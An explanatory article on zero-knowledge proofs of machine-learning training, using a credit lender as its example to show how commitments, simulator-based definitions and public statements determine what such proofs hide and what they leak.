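# What Zero Knowledge Conceals and Reveals in Proofs of Model Training

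## What a proof of training shows and who sees what

A zero-knowledge proof of training (zkPoT) is a cryptographic proof that a particular machine-learning model came from running a stated training procedure on a particular dataset. Whoever checks the proof sees neither the model nor the dataset. Zero-knowledge proofs date from the 1980s, but Garg, Goel and colleagues named and formally defined zkPoTs only in 2023, in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*. They also built a working version for logistic regression, one of the simplest models in common use.

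Their leading example is a company that sells loan or credit decisions as a service and is accused of skipping the steps meant to keep those decisions fair or its data private. Suppose a lender in that position trained its model on the records of past borrowers, and a regulator wants to know whether it followed the procedure it describes. The lender could hand everything over and let the regulator repeat the training, but it would rather not, because the records describe other people's finances and the model is part of its competitive advantage.

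### A training run

The lender's data has one record for each past borrower. Each record contains a row of numbers (income, existing debt, missed payments) and a label, which is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if not. The model is a list of numbers called weights. Logistic regression uses one weight for each number in the row. The model multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products, and turns the sum into a probability of default. Training searches for weights that bring these probabilities close to the labels.

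The search goes in steps. The lender picks some initial weights, shuffles the records into batches of $B$ records each, and changes the weights a little after every batch. Garg and colleagues write one step as

$$w_j \leftarrow w_{j-1} - \frac{a}{B}\, X_j^{\top}\big(f(X_j w_{j-1}) - y_j\big)$$

Here $w_{j-1}$ and $w_j$ are the weights before and after the step, $X_j$ holds the records in the batch, $y_j$ holds their labels, and $f$ is the function that turns sums into probabilities. The constant $a$ is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step.

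For example, a model might have a single weight, −0.4, and a batch of one borrower, who defaulted and whose entry is 0.5. The product of the weight and the entry is −0.2. Garg and colleagues use a simplified $f$ that adds ½ to any sum between −½ and ½ (it gives 0 below that range and 1 above it), so the predicted probability is 0.3. The label is 1, so the error is −0.7. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is −0.4 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.7 = −0.365, and the model now predicts a slightly higher probability of default for similar borrowers. A real run does this for every column and every batch, often going through the data several times.

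Training usually involves randomness in the shuffling of the data, and often in the initial weights. Computers generate these random choices from a seed, a starting number that determines all the later "random" ones. The data, seed and settings together should therefore determine the final weights, and Garg and colleagues write the model as the output of a public algorithm applied to data and randomness. In practice, floating-point arithmetic, the usual way for computers to handle fractions, can round differently from one machine to the next, so two honest runs can produce different weights. In *ZKBoost*, Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by using fixed-point arithmetic, where every number has a set count of digits after the point. They train models with XGBoost, a widely used method that builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those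 before it. The fixed-point version came within 1% of the accuracy of the standard one. Because the number format can affect the final weights, it belongs in the training specification, alongside the architecture, the algorithm, the number of steps, the batch size and the learning rate.

### Commitments

To prove something about data that nobody else may see, the lender must first bind itself to a specific dataset. It does this by computing a commitment, a short value derived from the data and some fresh randomness, and sending it to the regulator or posting it publicly.

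*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) informally defines two properties of a good commitment. A commitment is hiding if it reveals nothing about its contents, which protects the lender. It is binding if its maker cannot later open it to different contents. This protects the regulator, because the lender could otherwise wait to hear the complaint and then pick a dataset that answers it.

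The lender can open a commitment later to show the regulator its contents, or keep it closed permanently and only prove statements about those contents. A zkPoT takes the second approach. The lender commits separately to the dataset and the trained weights. Under the definition of Garg and colleagues, it also commits to the randomness of the run, though they add that the verifier may supply that randomness instead. This is useful because a lender that chooses its own seed could train a thousand models and keep the one it likes.

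### The proof and its three properties

The lender is now the prover and the regulator the verifier. The public statement is everything the verifier must know to check the claim, and the witness is the set of secrets that makes the claim true. Melissaris and colleagues write the relation between the two compactly. With $M$ for the model, $D$ for the dataset, and $r$ and $\rho$ for the randomness inside the commitments, the prover must know values such that

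$$C_M = \mathrm{Com}(M; r), \qquad C_D = \mathrm{Com}(D; \rho), \qquad M = \mathrm{Train}(D)$$

The commitments $C_M$ and $C_D$ and the algorithm Train are public, and everything else is part of the witness. In practice the witness also contains every intermediate value of the run, including the −0.2, 0.3 and −0.7 of the small example and their counterparts for each record and step. Proof software turns the run into a very long list of equations among these values and proves to the verifier that the prover holds numbers satisfying all of them.

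Three properties make this a zero-knowledge proof. Completeness means the verifier always accepts an honest lender's proof of a true claim. Soundness means the verifier rejects a cheating lender's proof, except with negligible probability. If the lender skipped half the steps or trained on a dataset other than the committed one, the equations do not hold, and it has no practical way to hide that. Most systems in this field assume that a cheating lender has limited computing power, which strictly speaking makes the result an argument instead of a proof. Zero knowledge means the verifier learns nothing from the exchange except that the claim is true. Cryptographers define "nothing" precisely using a simulator, an algorithm that imitates the exchange without having the secrets.

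In Garg and colleagues' formulation, the prover typically claims to have a model matching one commitment and a dataset matching another, and to have obtained the model by training on that dataset with a stated algorithm. The verifier receives the proof, the two commitments and the training specification. The lender does not reveal the borrowers' records, the weights, the intermediate values or the randomness used in the commitments. It also keeps the seed secret unless the verifier supplied it.

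The arrangement works today at the scale a lender might need, although it is slow. Garg and colleagues tested theirs on 262,144 records with 1,024 columns each. Training took about one second, proving took about 70 minutes, not counting a preparatory phase that they did not time, and checking took under half a minute. Melissaris and colleagues, some of whom work at JPMorgan, ran their protocol on 30,001 records of credit-card customers, including some who had defaulted. For a model of 100 trees, the proof took about 22 minutes over a fast local network and required 61 gigabytes of communication. Such proofs are less practical for large language models. According to Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, proving a single step of a light form of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), which changes only a small add-on to the model, takes two to four minutes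 for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. That is about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

### What an accepted proof leaves open

A regulator who accepts the proof knows that the committed model was trained on the committed data, but not whether the data are any good. The lender could have left out inconvenient borrowers or invented others before committing the data, then trained the model correctly on the result. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) state in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* that their system does not protect against manipulated data. For models trained on another model's output, Garg and colleagues suggest a partial remedy in which the source signs the data and the trainer proves that the signatures are valid.

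The proof also doesn't establish that the lender uses this model on actual applicants. The regulator needs a further proof, called a proof of inference, to show that a given score came from the committed model. Each new proof can be linked to the earlier ones by referring to the same two short commitments. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides the field into proofs about training, test results and single predictions.

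The label "proof of training" does not reliably indicate which of these a system offers. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a protocol in which a developer commits to a language model, an auditor picks some test sequences, and the developer proves what score the model gets on them. This takes far less computation than following every training step, and because the commitment comes first, the developer cannot tune the model to the test. The score is evidence of how the finished model performs, but the proof would succeed whatever data the developer had used. Liang and colleagues contrast their claim with Garg's on this point. Good test results would therefore not answer an accusation about how the lender trained its model.

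### Why keep the secrets, and from whom

Two reasons for concealing weights and training data recur. Companies treat both as trade secrets and may not be allowed to release some data, such as the medical records that Waiwitlikhit and colleagues give as an example. Disclosure would also defeat some of the claims that developers want to prove. Garg and colleagues point out that a developer can hardly prove its training protects customers' privacy by publishing their records. An owner accused of copying a model also does not want to publish the model to defend itself.

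The lender's regulator needs a second look, though, because in the European Union it could simply ask for the data. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples for the EU's AI Act, counts credit scoring for consumer loans and mortgages as a high-risk use. The text of the Act in the European Commission's *Article 74* makes a bank's financial supervisor responsible for such systems where they bear directly on its financial services, and grants the supervisor full access to the training data so far as its task requires. (The bulk of the duties for high-risk systems of this type apply from 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.)

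Claiming trade secrecy does not block disclosure to the authorities either. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises a case in which an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer wanted to know how the assessment worked. The Court of Justice held that a firm which believes the answer contains trade secrets or other people's protected data must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

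So a zkPoT is most useful to observers without such powers, including customers, investors, rights holders and regulators in other countries. A supervisor with full access would still benefit, because having the data does not show that the model was trained on that data. Without a proof, the supervisor would have to repeat the training to find out.

Whom a proof can convince depends on the protocol. In the interactive protocol of Melissaris and colleagues, the lender and regulator exchange messages throughout, and the result convinces the regulator but not the public. The system of Waiwitlikhit and colleagues produces proofs that the developer posts once and anyone can check afterwards, in about 10 milliseconds each. What users of the model see depends on how they access it. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), which proposes spot checks of the training run in place of zero-knowledge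 proofs, describes the usual arrangements. Someone who queries a model over the internet gets only its answers, while someone who downloads an open-weight model gets the architecture and all the weights.

### Four groups of information

What any of these observers can learn about the lender's secrets falls into four groups.

| Group | In the lender's case | Who usually sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Type of model, number of steps, batch size, learning rate, often the number of records | Everyone who checks the proof |
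| Transcript | The commitments and all the messages of the proof | The regulator, or the public if the lender posts a proof |
| Released weights | The trained model, if the lender sells or publishes it | Whoever obtains a copy |
| Proved outputs | An applicant's score, or the answer to an auditor's question, with a proof that it is correct | Applicants, auditors, sometimes everyone |

Zero knowledge covers only the transcript, not the other three. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues write that a proof reveals nothing about the private inputs "beyond what the output and public inputs contain", and that exception is broad. The protocol of Melissaris and colleagues hides the shape of every tree from the verifier, but its public parameters include the number of records, the number of columns, the number of trees and the learning rate. The verifier needs these values to know what it is checking, and a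 competitor who could see what the verifier sees would learn them too.

Strictly speaking, the commitments are part of the statement, because the claim refers to them. But Garg and colleagues require that the commitments and the proof together reveal nothing. It makes sense to group the commitments with the transcript, because only cryptography keeps their contents secret, whereas anyone can read the number of steps.

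Released weights and proved outputs can themselves reveal information about the training data, regardless of the proof. If the lender publishes its model, an outsider may be able to infer from the weights that a certain person was among the past borrowers, with or without a proof. Differential privacy limits that kind of inference by adding noise so that no single record makes much difference to the result. Answers to an auditor's questions can also reveal individual records. Suppose the regulator asks how many borrowers in the committed dataset defaulted, and then asks the same about all borrowers except one. Even if both answers come with flawless zero-knowledge proofs, the regulator learns whether that one person defaulted by subtracting one answer from the other.

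## The zero-knowledge definition: what a simulator can produce without the secrets

The idea that the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true is hard to define. Lindell (2017), in *How To Simulate It*, explains the difficulty using encryption. A definition of secure encryption cannot require that nobody who sees the encrypted message can state any fact about its contents, because an eavesdropper may already know that the message is in English. Similarly, the lender's regulator has a fair idea of what borrowers earn and how often they default before any proof arrives, so no protocol could meet a definition that demanded complete ignorance.

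Cryptographers therefore compare what the regulator can work out from the public statement and the transcript of the proof with what it can work out from the public statement alone. If it can work out just as much without the transcript, the regulator learned nothing from the transcript.

To prove that a protocol is zero-knowledge, cryptographers construct a simulator that produces transcripts nobody can tell from real ones, without using the witness. A regulator could run the simulator on its own computer, so it could deduce nothing from the lender's transcript that it couldn't deduce from one it generated itself.

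"Learning" here means gaining knowledge, which is different from receiving information. *Quantifying Knowledge Complexity* (Goldreich and Petrank, 1997) gives the example of Alice sending Bob a long string of random bits. By the usual measure, Bob has received as much information as a message of that length can hold. But he has gained no knowledge, because he could have produced such a string himself by tossing a coin.

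### A proof small enough to do by hand

A proof of a training run is far too long to write out, but Schnorr's protocol, the opening example in *On Σ-protocols* (Damgård, 2010), fits in a few lines. In it, the prover shows that it knows a secret exponent.

All the arithmetic is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 23. The public base is $g = 2$. Since $2^{11} = 2048$ leaves a remainder of 1, the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps, and exponents only matter modulo 11. The prover's secret is $w = 7$. It publishes $h = 2^7 = 128$, which leaves 13, and claims to know an exponent that turns 2 into 13. The exchange has three messages:

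1. The prover picks a random $r$ from 0 to 10, say 4, and sends $a = 2^4 = 16$.
2. The verifier picks a random challenge $e$ from 0 to 7, say 3, and sends it.
3. The prover replies with $z = r + ew = 4 + 3 \times 7 = 25$, which is 3 modulo 11.

The verifier then checks that $g^z = a\,h^e$. The left side is $2^3 = 8$. The right side is $16 \times 13^3$, which also reduces to 8, so the verifier accepts. The transcript is (16, 3, 3).

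The simulator has the public numbers 23, 11, 2 and 13, but not the secret 7. It works backwards, first picking the reply and the challenge at random, say $z = 9$ and $e = 2$. Then it calculates the first message that makes the check succeed, $a = g^z h^{-e}$. When divided by 23, $2^9$ leaves 6 and $13^2$ leaves 8. Dividing by 8 is the same as multiplying by 3, because $8 \times 3 = 24$ leaves 1. So $a = 6 \times 3 = 18$, and the simulated transcript is (18, 2, 9). It passes the check, since $18 \times 8 = 144$ leaves 6, the same as $2^9$.

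The simulated transcripts have exactly the same distribution as the real ones. In a real exchange there are 11 choices of $r$ and 8 of $e$, which together determine $z$, so there are 88 equally likely transcripts. The simulation has 11 choices of $z$ and 8 of $e$, which together determine $a$, and it produces the same 88 transcripts with equal probability. For example, a real prover that picked $r = 6$ and received the challenge 2 would also have produced (18, 2, 9).

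This does not let a prover cheat, because the simulator picks its numbers in a different order from the real protocol, as the notes for CS 171 (2024), a Berkeley course that Garg taught, point out. A live prover must send $a$ before it sees $e$, and soundness, which is a separate property, depends on that order. An interactive proof therefore convinces the regulator, but a recording of it does not convince the public, because the regulator could have written the recording without the lender.

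### Verifiers that break the rules

The simulator chose the challenge in advance, which works only because an honest verifier chooses it at random. A dishonest verifier might calculate the challenge from the prover's first message, for instance as the remainder when $a$ is divided by 8. The simulated transcript above happens to fit that rule, because dividing 18 by 8 leaves 2, the challenge the simulator chose. Usually the simulator would have to discard its attempt and try again, and it would need eight attempts on average.

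The simulator can easily make eight attempts. But with only eight possible challenges, a cheating prover could guess the right one too often, so real protocols use an astronomically large number of them. The simulator then has almost no chance of guessing the challenge that a dishonest verifier would send. Damgård therefore describes Schnorr's protocol as honest-verifier zero knowledge, but not as known to be zero knowledge in general. Nobody has shown that a malicious verifier can learn $w$, even over many exchanges, but the simulation argument does not rule it out.

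Vadhan (2005) proves in *An Unconditional Study of Computational Zero Knowledge* that every problem with an honest-verifier zero-knowledge proof also has a proof that is zero knowledge against any verifier. The result doesn't guarantee that the original protocol has this stronger property, so someone worried about dishonest verifiers may have to replace the protocol they have.

The distinction matters for training because some systems promise only the weaker property. The security analysis of Liang and colleagues' evaluation proof, described earlier, assumes a semi-honest auditor, who follows the protocol but tries to learn whatever they can from the transcript. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023), a system for proving neural network training, makes the same assumption about its verifier and gives a government agency as an example. The assumption seems reasonable for a financial supervisor,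 but less so for a competitor posing as a customer. Lindell warns that some natural protocols with semi-honest security break completely if the adversary merely chooses its random numbers non-randomly.

One solution is to leave the verifier no choices. In the Fiat–Shamir method, which Garg and colleagues use for parts of their proof, the prover computes each challenge by applying a hash function to its own earlier messages. People who download the finished proof send no messages, so they cannot misbehave. To show that such a proof is zero knowledge, cryptographers usually treat the hash function as if it were perfectly random.

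### The definition for proofs of training

Garg and colleagues build their definition from a public learning algorithm $C$ and three procedures:

- $\mathrm{Commit}(\text{data}, \text{rand})$ outputs $\sigma$, a commitment to the data and the randomness of the run.
- $\mathrm{Prove}(\text{data}, \text{rand})$ outputs the model, a commitment $\sigma'$ to the model, and a proof $\pi$.
- $\mathrm{Verify}(\sigma, \sigma', \pi)$ outputs 1 to accept or 0 to reject.

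The verifier sees $\sigma$, $\sigma'$ and $\pi$. Zero knowledge requires a simulator such that, for any data and any randomness,

$$\mathrm{Sim}(1^\lambda) \approx (\sigma, \sigma', \pi)$$

The sign ≈ means that the two sides are hard to tell apart. The security parameter $\lambda$ is a number that sets how hard the cryptography is to break, and $1^\lambda$ is a conventional way of passing it to an algorithm. The simulator receives only $1^\lambda$, with no records, weights or seed, and has to make up the two commitments and the proof.

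Garg and colleagues introduce this condition as a guarantee that the proof reveals nothing about the model, but it protects the data just as strongly. The simulator has a single output distribution, which must match the real transcript for every dataset. A transcript from the lender's actual borrowers and one from a table filled with zeros therefore both look like the simulator's output, so they also look like each other.

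The condition also requires the commitment procedure to draw its own randomness. If $\sigma$ depended only on the data and the seed, each choice of data and seed would have exactly one commitment, and a simulator given neither could not produce it.

#### Where the sizes went

Taken literally, this definition seems too strict. The size of Garg and colleagues' proof grows linearly with the number of records, and is somewhat under 350 megabytes for 262,144 of them. A lender with a tenth of the records would send a much shorter proof. The simulator is given only $\lambda$, so it can't match the proof sizes of both lenders, and anyone could see the mismatch from the file size. More compact proof systems have the same problem on a smaller scale, since their proofs still grow slowly with the length of the computation.

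The definition works only if the public algorithm $C$ already fixes every size that affects the transcript. "Any data" then means any data of the shape that $C$ accepts, for example 262,144 records with 1,024 columns, processed in a set number of steps. The definition allows a different simulator for each $C$, so the designer can build those numbers into the simulator.

A reader can therefore tell what a zero-knowledge claim about training allows the transcript to leak by checking what information the simulator needs. Lindell's definition of secure encryption makes this allowance explicit. The simulator receives the length of the message and encrypts a string of zeros of that length, so the definition does not require a scheme to hide the length. In the definition of Garg and colleagues, the equivalent information is part of $C$, where a reader can easily miss it.

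### The general form

The usual definition makes the allowance visible by giving the simulator the public statement. Write $x$ for the statement, $w$ for the witness, and $R$ for the set of all pairs in which $w$ makes $x$ true. The condition is

$$\mathrm{Sim}(x) \approx \mathrm{View}_V(x, w) \qquad \text{for every } (x, w) \in R$$

where $\mathrm{View}_V$ is everything the verifier $V$ sees during the proof, including its own random choices. Honest-verifier zero knowledge asks for this only when $V$ follows the protocol. Full zero knowledge asks for a suitable simulator for every efficient $V$, however it behaves. In the Schnorr example $x$ consisted of 23, 11, 2 and 13, and in a proof of training it contains the training specification, the sizes and the two commitments.

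The general form therefore gives the simulator the real commitments, whereas Garg and colleagues' definition requires the simulator to produce them itself. Melissaris and colleagues use the general form when they state that their proof leaks nothing about the dataset or the model "beyond the commitments", and this form does not limit what the commitments themselves leak. A developer could publish a badly designed commitment that lets people confirm guesses about the data, attach a perfect zero-knowledge proof, and still satisfy the definition. Anyone who relies on the general form has to check separately that the commitments are hiding. Garg and colleagues' definition already requires this, because a simulator without the data could not imitate a commitment that noticeably depended on it.

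#### When the model is public

Some developers want to publish the weights and keep only the data secret. Garg and colleagues note that an "analogous definition" covers this case, without writing it out. It would read roughly

$$\mathrm{Sim}(1^\lambda, \text{model}) \approx (\sigma, \pi)$$

The simulator now receives the weights, so the proof may depend on them in any way. A protocol that attached the weights to the proof would violate the private-model definition but satisfy this one. A protocol that attached the number of borrowers who defaulted would normally violate both, because the simulator generally cannot calculate that number from the weights. This definition guarantees that the proof reveals nothing about the data beyond what the weights already reveal, but it does not limit how much the weights reveal.

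A lender might also prove its training privately now and publish the weights next year. Publishing them does not make the old transcript dangerous, at least if ≈ has the meaning Lindell gives it. The private-model condition applies to each dataset separately, and Lindell's definition allows distinguishers with information about that dataset built in. Even someone who holds the weights therefore cannot tell the real transcript from a simulated one, so the transcript gives them nothing new.

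#### zkDL and its oracle

Theorem C.2 in Sun and colleagues' paper splits the simulator in two. The first part, $S_1$, receives the security parameter and some public parameters, and makes up the commitments. The second part, $S_2$, receives those commitments and makes up the proof. It has access to an oracle, an imaginary helper that instantly answers one type of question, in this case about "the correctness of the training procedure". According to the theorem, no efficient algorithm can tell the made-up commitments and proof from real ones.

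The network's size is not listed among the inputs to $S_1$, but it is implicit in them. The verifier and the developer agree in advance on the network's structure, the number of steps and the learning rates. The public parameters are the fixed values used to compute the commitments, and their number depends on the length of the lists that the developer commits to.

An oracle that only confirms that the statement is true is harmless, even though a simulator is supposed to work without help. *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* uses such an oracle in its informal definition of zero knowledge: whatever the verifier could generate after seeing the proof, it could also generate if a trusted oracle told it only that the statement was true. One way to measure such help, from Goldreich and Petrank, is to count the bits the simulator receives. A correctness oracle for the whole run supplies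 one bit, which the simulator could supply itself because the definition covers only true statements and the answer is always "yes".

The published proof of the theorem is only a sketch. It assembles $S_2$ from smaller simulators, one for each class of committed arrays, and these rely on oracle access to "the evaluation" of the array at a particular point. An evaluation is a weighted sum of all the numbers in the array. If the oracle returns that sum, it gives the simulator up to about 255 bits that depend on the secret data, and the definition would then permit the transcript to leak them. The sketch doesn't explain how the combined simulator, which has only the correctness oracle, could do without these values. The theorem assumes zero-knowledge versions of the underlying subprotocols, so the combined simulator can probably do without them because random masks make the evaluations look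 random. But the result as stated requires those masks to cover every value the verifier sees.

### How close the imitation must be

The sign ≈ has three standard meanings, which Goldreich and Petrank set out in order of strictness.

Perfect zero knowledge means that the real and simulated transcripts have identical distributions. The Schnorr example meets this standard for an honest verifier because the real protocol and the simulator produce the same 88 transcripts, all equally likely.

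Statistical zero knowledge allows a negligible difference between the distributions of simulated and real transcripts. Suppose a prover hides a digit from 0 to 9 by adding a random number from 0 to 9,999 and revealing the sum. The sum is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9,999 if the digit is 0, and anything from 9 to 10,008 if it is 9. A verifier can tell these two cases apart only if the sum is below 9 or above 9,999, which happens 9 times in 10,000 in either case. Extending the range of the random number makes that chance as small as the designer likes. Garg and colleagues' protocol masks numbers this way when it rounds them.

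Computational zero knowledge allows the two distributions to be completely different, provided that no efficient algorithm can tell. For every efficient test $D$ that looks at a transcript and outputs 0 or 1,

$$\big|\Pr[D(\text{real}) = 1] - \Pr[D(\text{simulated}) = 1]\big| \le \mu(\lambda)$$

where $\mu$ is negligible, meaning that it eventually shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in $\lambda$.

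For a lender, the practical difference is how long the secrets stay safe. Computational zero knowledge depends on some mathematical problem being hard to solve, and an observer can store a transcript until somebody solves it. Perfect and statistical zero knowledge don't have this weakness, because the transcript contains no information about the secrets, or almost none in the statistical case. Sun and colleagues' theorem proves computational zero knowledge, while Garg and colleagues' definition doesn't specify which kind ≈ means.

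A designer can choose which side to protect permanently. Liang and colleagues add a uniformly random value to each row of committed numbers, which makes the commitment uniformly random whatever the row contains. The hiding is therefore perfect, but the binding depends on the difficulty of finding secret exponents like the $w$ above. If someone discovered a fast way to find them in 2040, dishonest developers could open their commitments to false contents, but the old commitments would still not reveal any weights. This seems the better choice when borrowers' records or valuable models are at stake.

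### Two limits of the definition

The first limit is that the truth of a statement can itself be sensitive. Garg and colleagues suggest that a verifier might ask for a further proof that the committed dataset contains specific examples. If the lender proves that its dataset contains a certain woman's record, everyone who checks the proof learns that she borrowed money, even if the transcript is perfectly zero knowledge. The definition allows this because it takes the truth of the statement for granted.

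The second limit arises when only one witness fits the statement. Goldreich and Petrank illustrate it with a large number and its prime factors. The number determines its factors, so telling Bob the factors adds no information in the strict sense, but it still helps him greatly because he could not have found them in any reasonable time. A zero-knowledge proof avoids giving Bob that help, but it cannot stop him from finding the factors if he has enough computing power. In the Schnorr example, he needs very little computing power to find the secret. The powers of 2 modulo 23 are 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, and the published 13 is the seventh, so $w = 7$. Real systems use numbers too large for this kind of search to be practical.

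Secrecy is stronger when a statement has several possible witnesses. Damgård describes a variant of Schnorr's protocol in which the prover shows that it knows the secret behind one of two public values. No verifier can tell which one from the conversation, even if it cheats and has unlimited computing power. The same reasoning favours perfectly hiding commitments in a proof of training. Every dataset of the right shape fits such a commitment for some choice of its randomness, so even a verifier with unlimited computing power could not identify the real one from the commitment. If a commitment is perfectly binding instead, only one dataset fits, and its secrecy depends on how hard it is to find.

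Publishing the model can narrow the field again. Take the single training step from the lender's small example, where one borrower's record moved the weight from −0.4 to −0.365 with a learning rate of 0.1. Suppose the training specification fixes the initial weight and the lender publishes the final one. Anyone can then calculate that the borrower's entry $x$ and label $y$ satisfy

$$x\,\big(f(-0.4x) - y\big) = -0.35$$

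Only two records produce the published weight, an entry of 0.5 for a borrower who defaulted and an entry of −0.5 for one who did not. If the entry is an amount of debt, it cannot be negative, so solving a quadratic equation is enough to find the true record. A real training run combines many records over many steps and is much harder to reverse. A proof of this small run could still satisfy the public-model definition perfectly, even though the weight reveals the record, because the simulator also receives the weight and could solve the same equation.

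## What the public statement discloses: architecture, steps, dataset size and hyperparameters

A zero-knowledge proof does not hide anything in the public statement. For a proof of training, that statement normally includes the architecture, the number of steps, the number of records and the hyperparameters (settings the developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate and batch size).

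Some of these values are public inputs, which the developer writes into the statement. Others are part of the circuit, the fixed list of equations that the secret values must satisfy. Observers can sometimes infer a number that appears in neither place by counting the commitments the developer posts and measuring the length of the proof.

### Architecture

The verifier needs to know the architecture because it determines which equations the proof checks. Checking a step of logistic regression takes one multiplication per column for each record, a sum, and one application of $f$, while a neural network needs equations for every layer. If the regulator accepted proofs about a circuit it had never seen, the lender could supply a circuit whose only equation was that the committed model equals itself, which any weights would satisfy.

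Most systems therefore put the architecture in the circuit, where everyone who checks the proof can see it. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' system, ZkAudit, hides a model's weights but reveals its architecture, and they count this disclosure as one of the system's two major limitations.

A competitor learns more from the architecture of a neural network than from that of a logistic regression. For logistic regression, the architecture is just the number of columns, so a rival bank would learn how many facts the lender holds about each borrower. If the number rose from 40 to 55 between one year's proof and the next, the rival might guess that the lender had bought data from a new source. For a neural network, the architecture includes the number, type and width of its layers, which may have taken months of experiments to choose. A rival could also use these details to estimate how much computation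 each prediction takes.

The shape of a decision tree can reveal information about the training data, because training determines that shape. XGBoost, for example, prunes a branch when splitting the borrowers' records further would not improve the predictions. According to Melissaris and colleagues, earlier work on proofs of training and inference leaked the shape of the trees. Their protocol, ZKBoost, publishes the number of trees and the maximum depth $h$, and pads every tree with dummy branches until it has $2^h$ leaves. At a maximum depth of 5, a model of 100 trees always has 3,200 leaves, and an outsider cannot tell how many are real.

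The length of a proof can also depend on the architecture. *AI Auditing with ZK* (Alluri, 2024), a talk comparing several systems, lists proof sizes for Kaizen, a system for neural networks: 1,021 kilobytes for the small image-recognition network LeNet, 1,255 for AlexNet and 1,627 for VGG-11. Leaving the architecture out of the statement would do little to hide it if the proof size still distinguished between the likely candidates.

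### Number of steps

A claim that a model was trained means little unless it includes the number of training steps. Otherwise, the lender could take someone else's model, train it for a single step on its own data, and truthfully state that gradient descent produced the result.

ZkAudit makes the number of steps easy to see. The developer first commits to each record separately, sorts the commitments in dictionary order, and posts the list. It takes a shuffling order from a public source of time-stamped random bits. Then, for each training batch, it proves that it correctly calculated the predictions, each weight's contribution to the error, and the resulting change in the weights. Finally, it posts the proofs and a commitment to the final weights.

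For $D$ records and $T$ steps, this produces at most $D + 4T$ hashes, commitments and proofs, so a developer that trains on 10,000 records for 500 steps would produce at most 12,000. The list of record commitments has exactly 10,000 entries, so anyone can count the records. If the developer posts one proof per batch, anyone can count the steps too.

A reader of the statement can calculate the number of passes through the data by multiplying the number of steps by the batch size and dividing by the number of records. From the step count and the architecture, the reader can also estimate fairly well how much computing power, and therefore money, went into the model. That disclosure might matter a great deal to the developer of a large language model, though it is unimportant for a logistic regression that trains in one second.

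*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents a different approach, Kaizen, in which each step's proof also confirms that the previous step's proof was valid. The latest proof therefore covers the whole run and doesn't get longer as training continues. The developer also doesn't have to fix the number of steps in advance. For a version of VGG-11 with 10 million parameters and batches of 16, the proof is 1.36 megabytes and the verifier checks it in 103 milliseconds, regardless of the number of steps.

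Producing the proof takes 22 minutes per step. Alluri gives a figure of about 15 minutes, as do Liang and colleagues, presumably from a later version. Even at that speed, proving a run of 1,000 steps would take about ten days.

A proof of constant length can still reveal the number of steps. In the usual form of this technique, called incrementally verifiable computation, the verifier takes the step number as an input. Kaizen also generates a new commitment and proof after every step, so if the developer publishes them all, anyone can count the steps. To keep the number secret, the developer would have to publish only the final commitment and proof, with a statement that omits the number of steps.

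### Number of records

The proof has to cover every record, so the number of records affects the size of the circuit. It also affects how useful the proof is, because a regulator would judge a credit model trained on 12 borrowers differently from one trained on 262,144.

For a lender, the dataset size may be the most sensitive number in the statement. It is roughly the number of past borrowers whose loans have ended, so a lender that publishes a new proof every quarter shows its rivals how fast the business is growing.

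ZKBoost makes the dataset size public, and ZkAudit discloses it through its list of commitments. In the protocol of Garg and colleagues, an observer can also estimate it from the size of the proof. The online part of the proof, which depends on both the data and the model, takes up 196 megabytes for 262,144 records, or about 750 bytes per record. A 98-megabyte online part made with the same settings therefore suggests a dataset of about 131,000 records.

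The proof's length depends on the number of batches processed, not the number of distinct records. Garg and colleagues measured 765.4 kilobytes per batch of 1,024 records with 1,024 columns, and 256 such batches come to 196 megabytes. The 98-megabyte proof therefore contains 128 batches, or 131,072 records if every batch is full and the lender went through the data once. Going through 65,536 records twice would produce a proof of the same length.

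The measurements for other sizes fit a simple formula. With $B$ records in a batch and $d$ columns, each batch adds about $0.589B + 0.159d$ kilobytes, so a single pass through $N$ records gives

$$\text{length} \approx 0.589\,N + 0.159\,\frac{N d}{B} \ \text{kilobytes}$$

If the lender had used batches of 128 instead of 1,024, the same 98 megabytes would imply only about 53,000 records. The observer therefore needs the batch size, which is in the training specification.

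An observer who already knows the number of records can rearrange the formula to find the number of columns. In Garg and colleagues' measurements, going from 512 to 1,024 columns makes the proof 12% longer with a batch size of 1,024 and 52% longer with a batch size of 128, although they describe the proof size as independent of the number of columns.

Other designs weaken the relationship between training length and proof size without removing it. In zkDL, Sun and colleagues merge the proofs of similar operations from different layers and steps. The proof then grows only with the logarithm of the number of merged operations, and the commitments grow with the square root of the amount of data they cover. Quadrupling the number of steps would roughly double the size of the commitments, so an observer could still draw conclusions about the length of training.

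### Learning rate, batch size and other settings

The learning rate and batch size appear in the formula for each training step, so the verifier cannot check the step without some constraint on them. In the lender's one-borrower example, a learning rate of 0.1 moved the weight from −0.4 to −0.365. A learning rate of $a$ would have moved it to $-0.4 + 0.35a$, so a learning rate of 10 would give a weight of 3.1. If the lender could choose $a$ freely and keep it secret, it could reach any weight above −0.4, and the proof would show almost nothing even though it was valid.

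This trick is much less effective on a model with thousands of weights, because the lender cannot control all of them with a single number. It would have more freedom to cheat if it could pick a separate secret learning rate for each of several thousand steps.

ZKBoost makes an unusually large number of settings public. Besides the sizes and the learning rate, they include the number of bins (the intervals into which the algorithm sorts each column's values) and two regularisers, which penalise overcomplicated trees.

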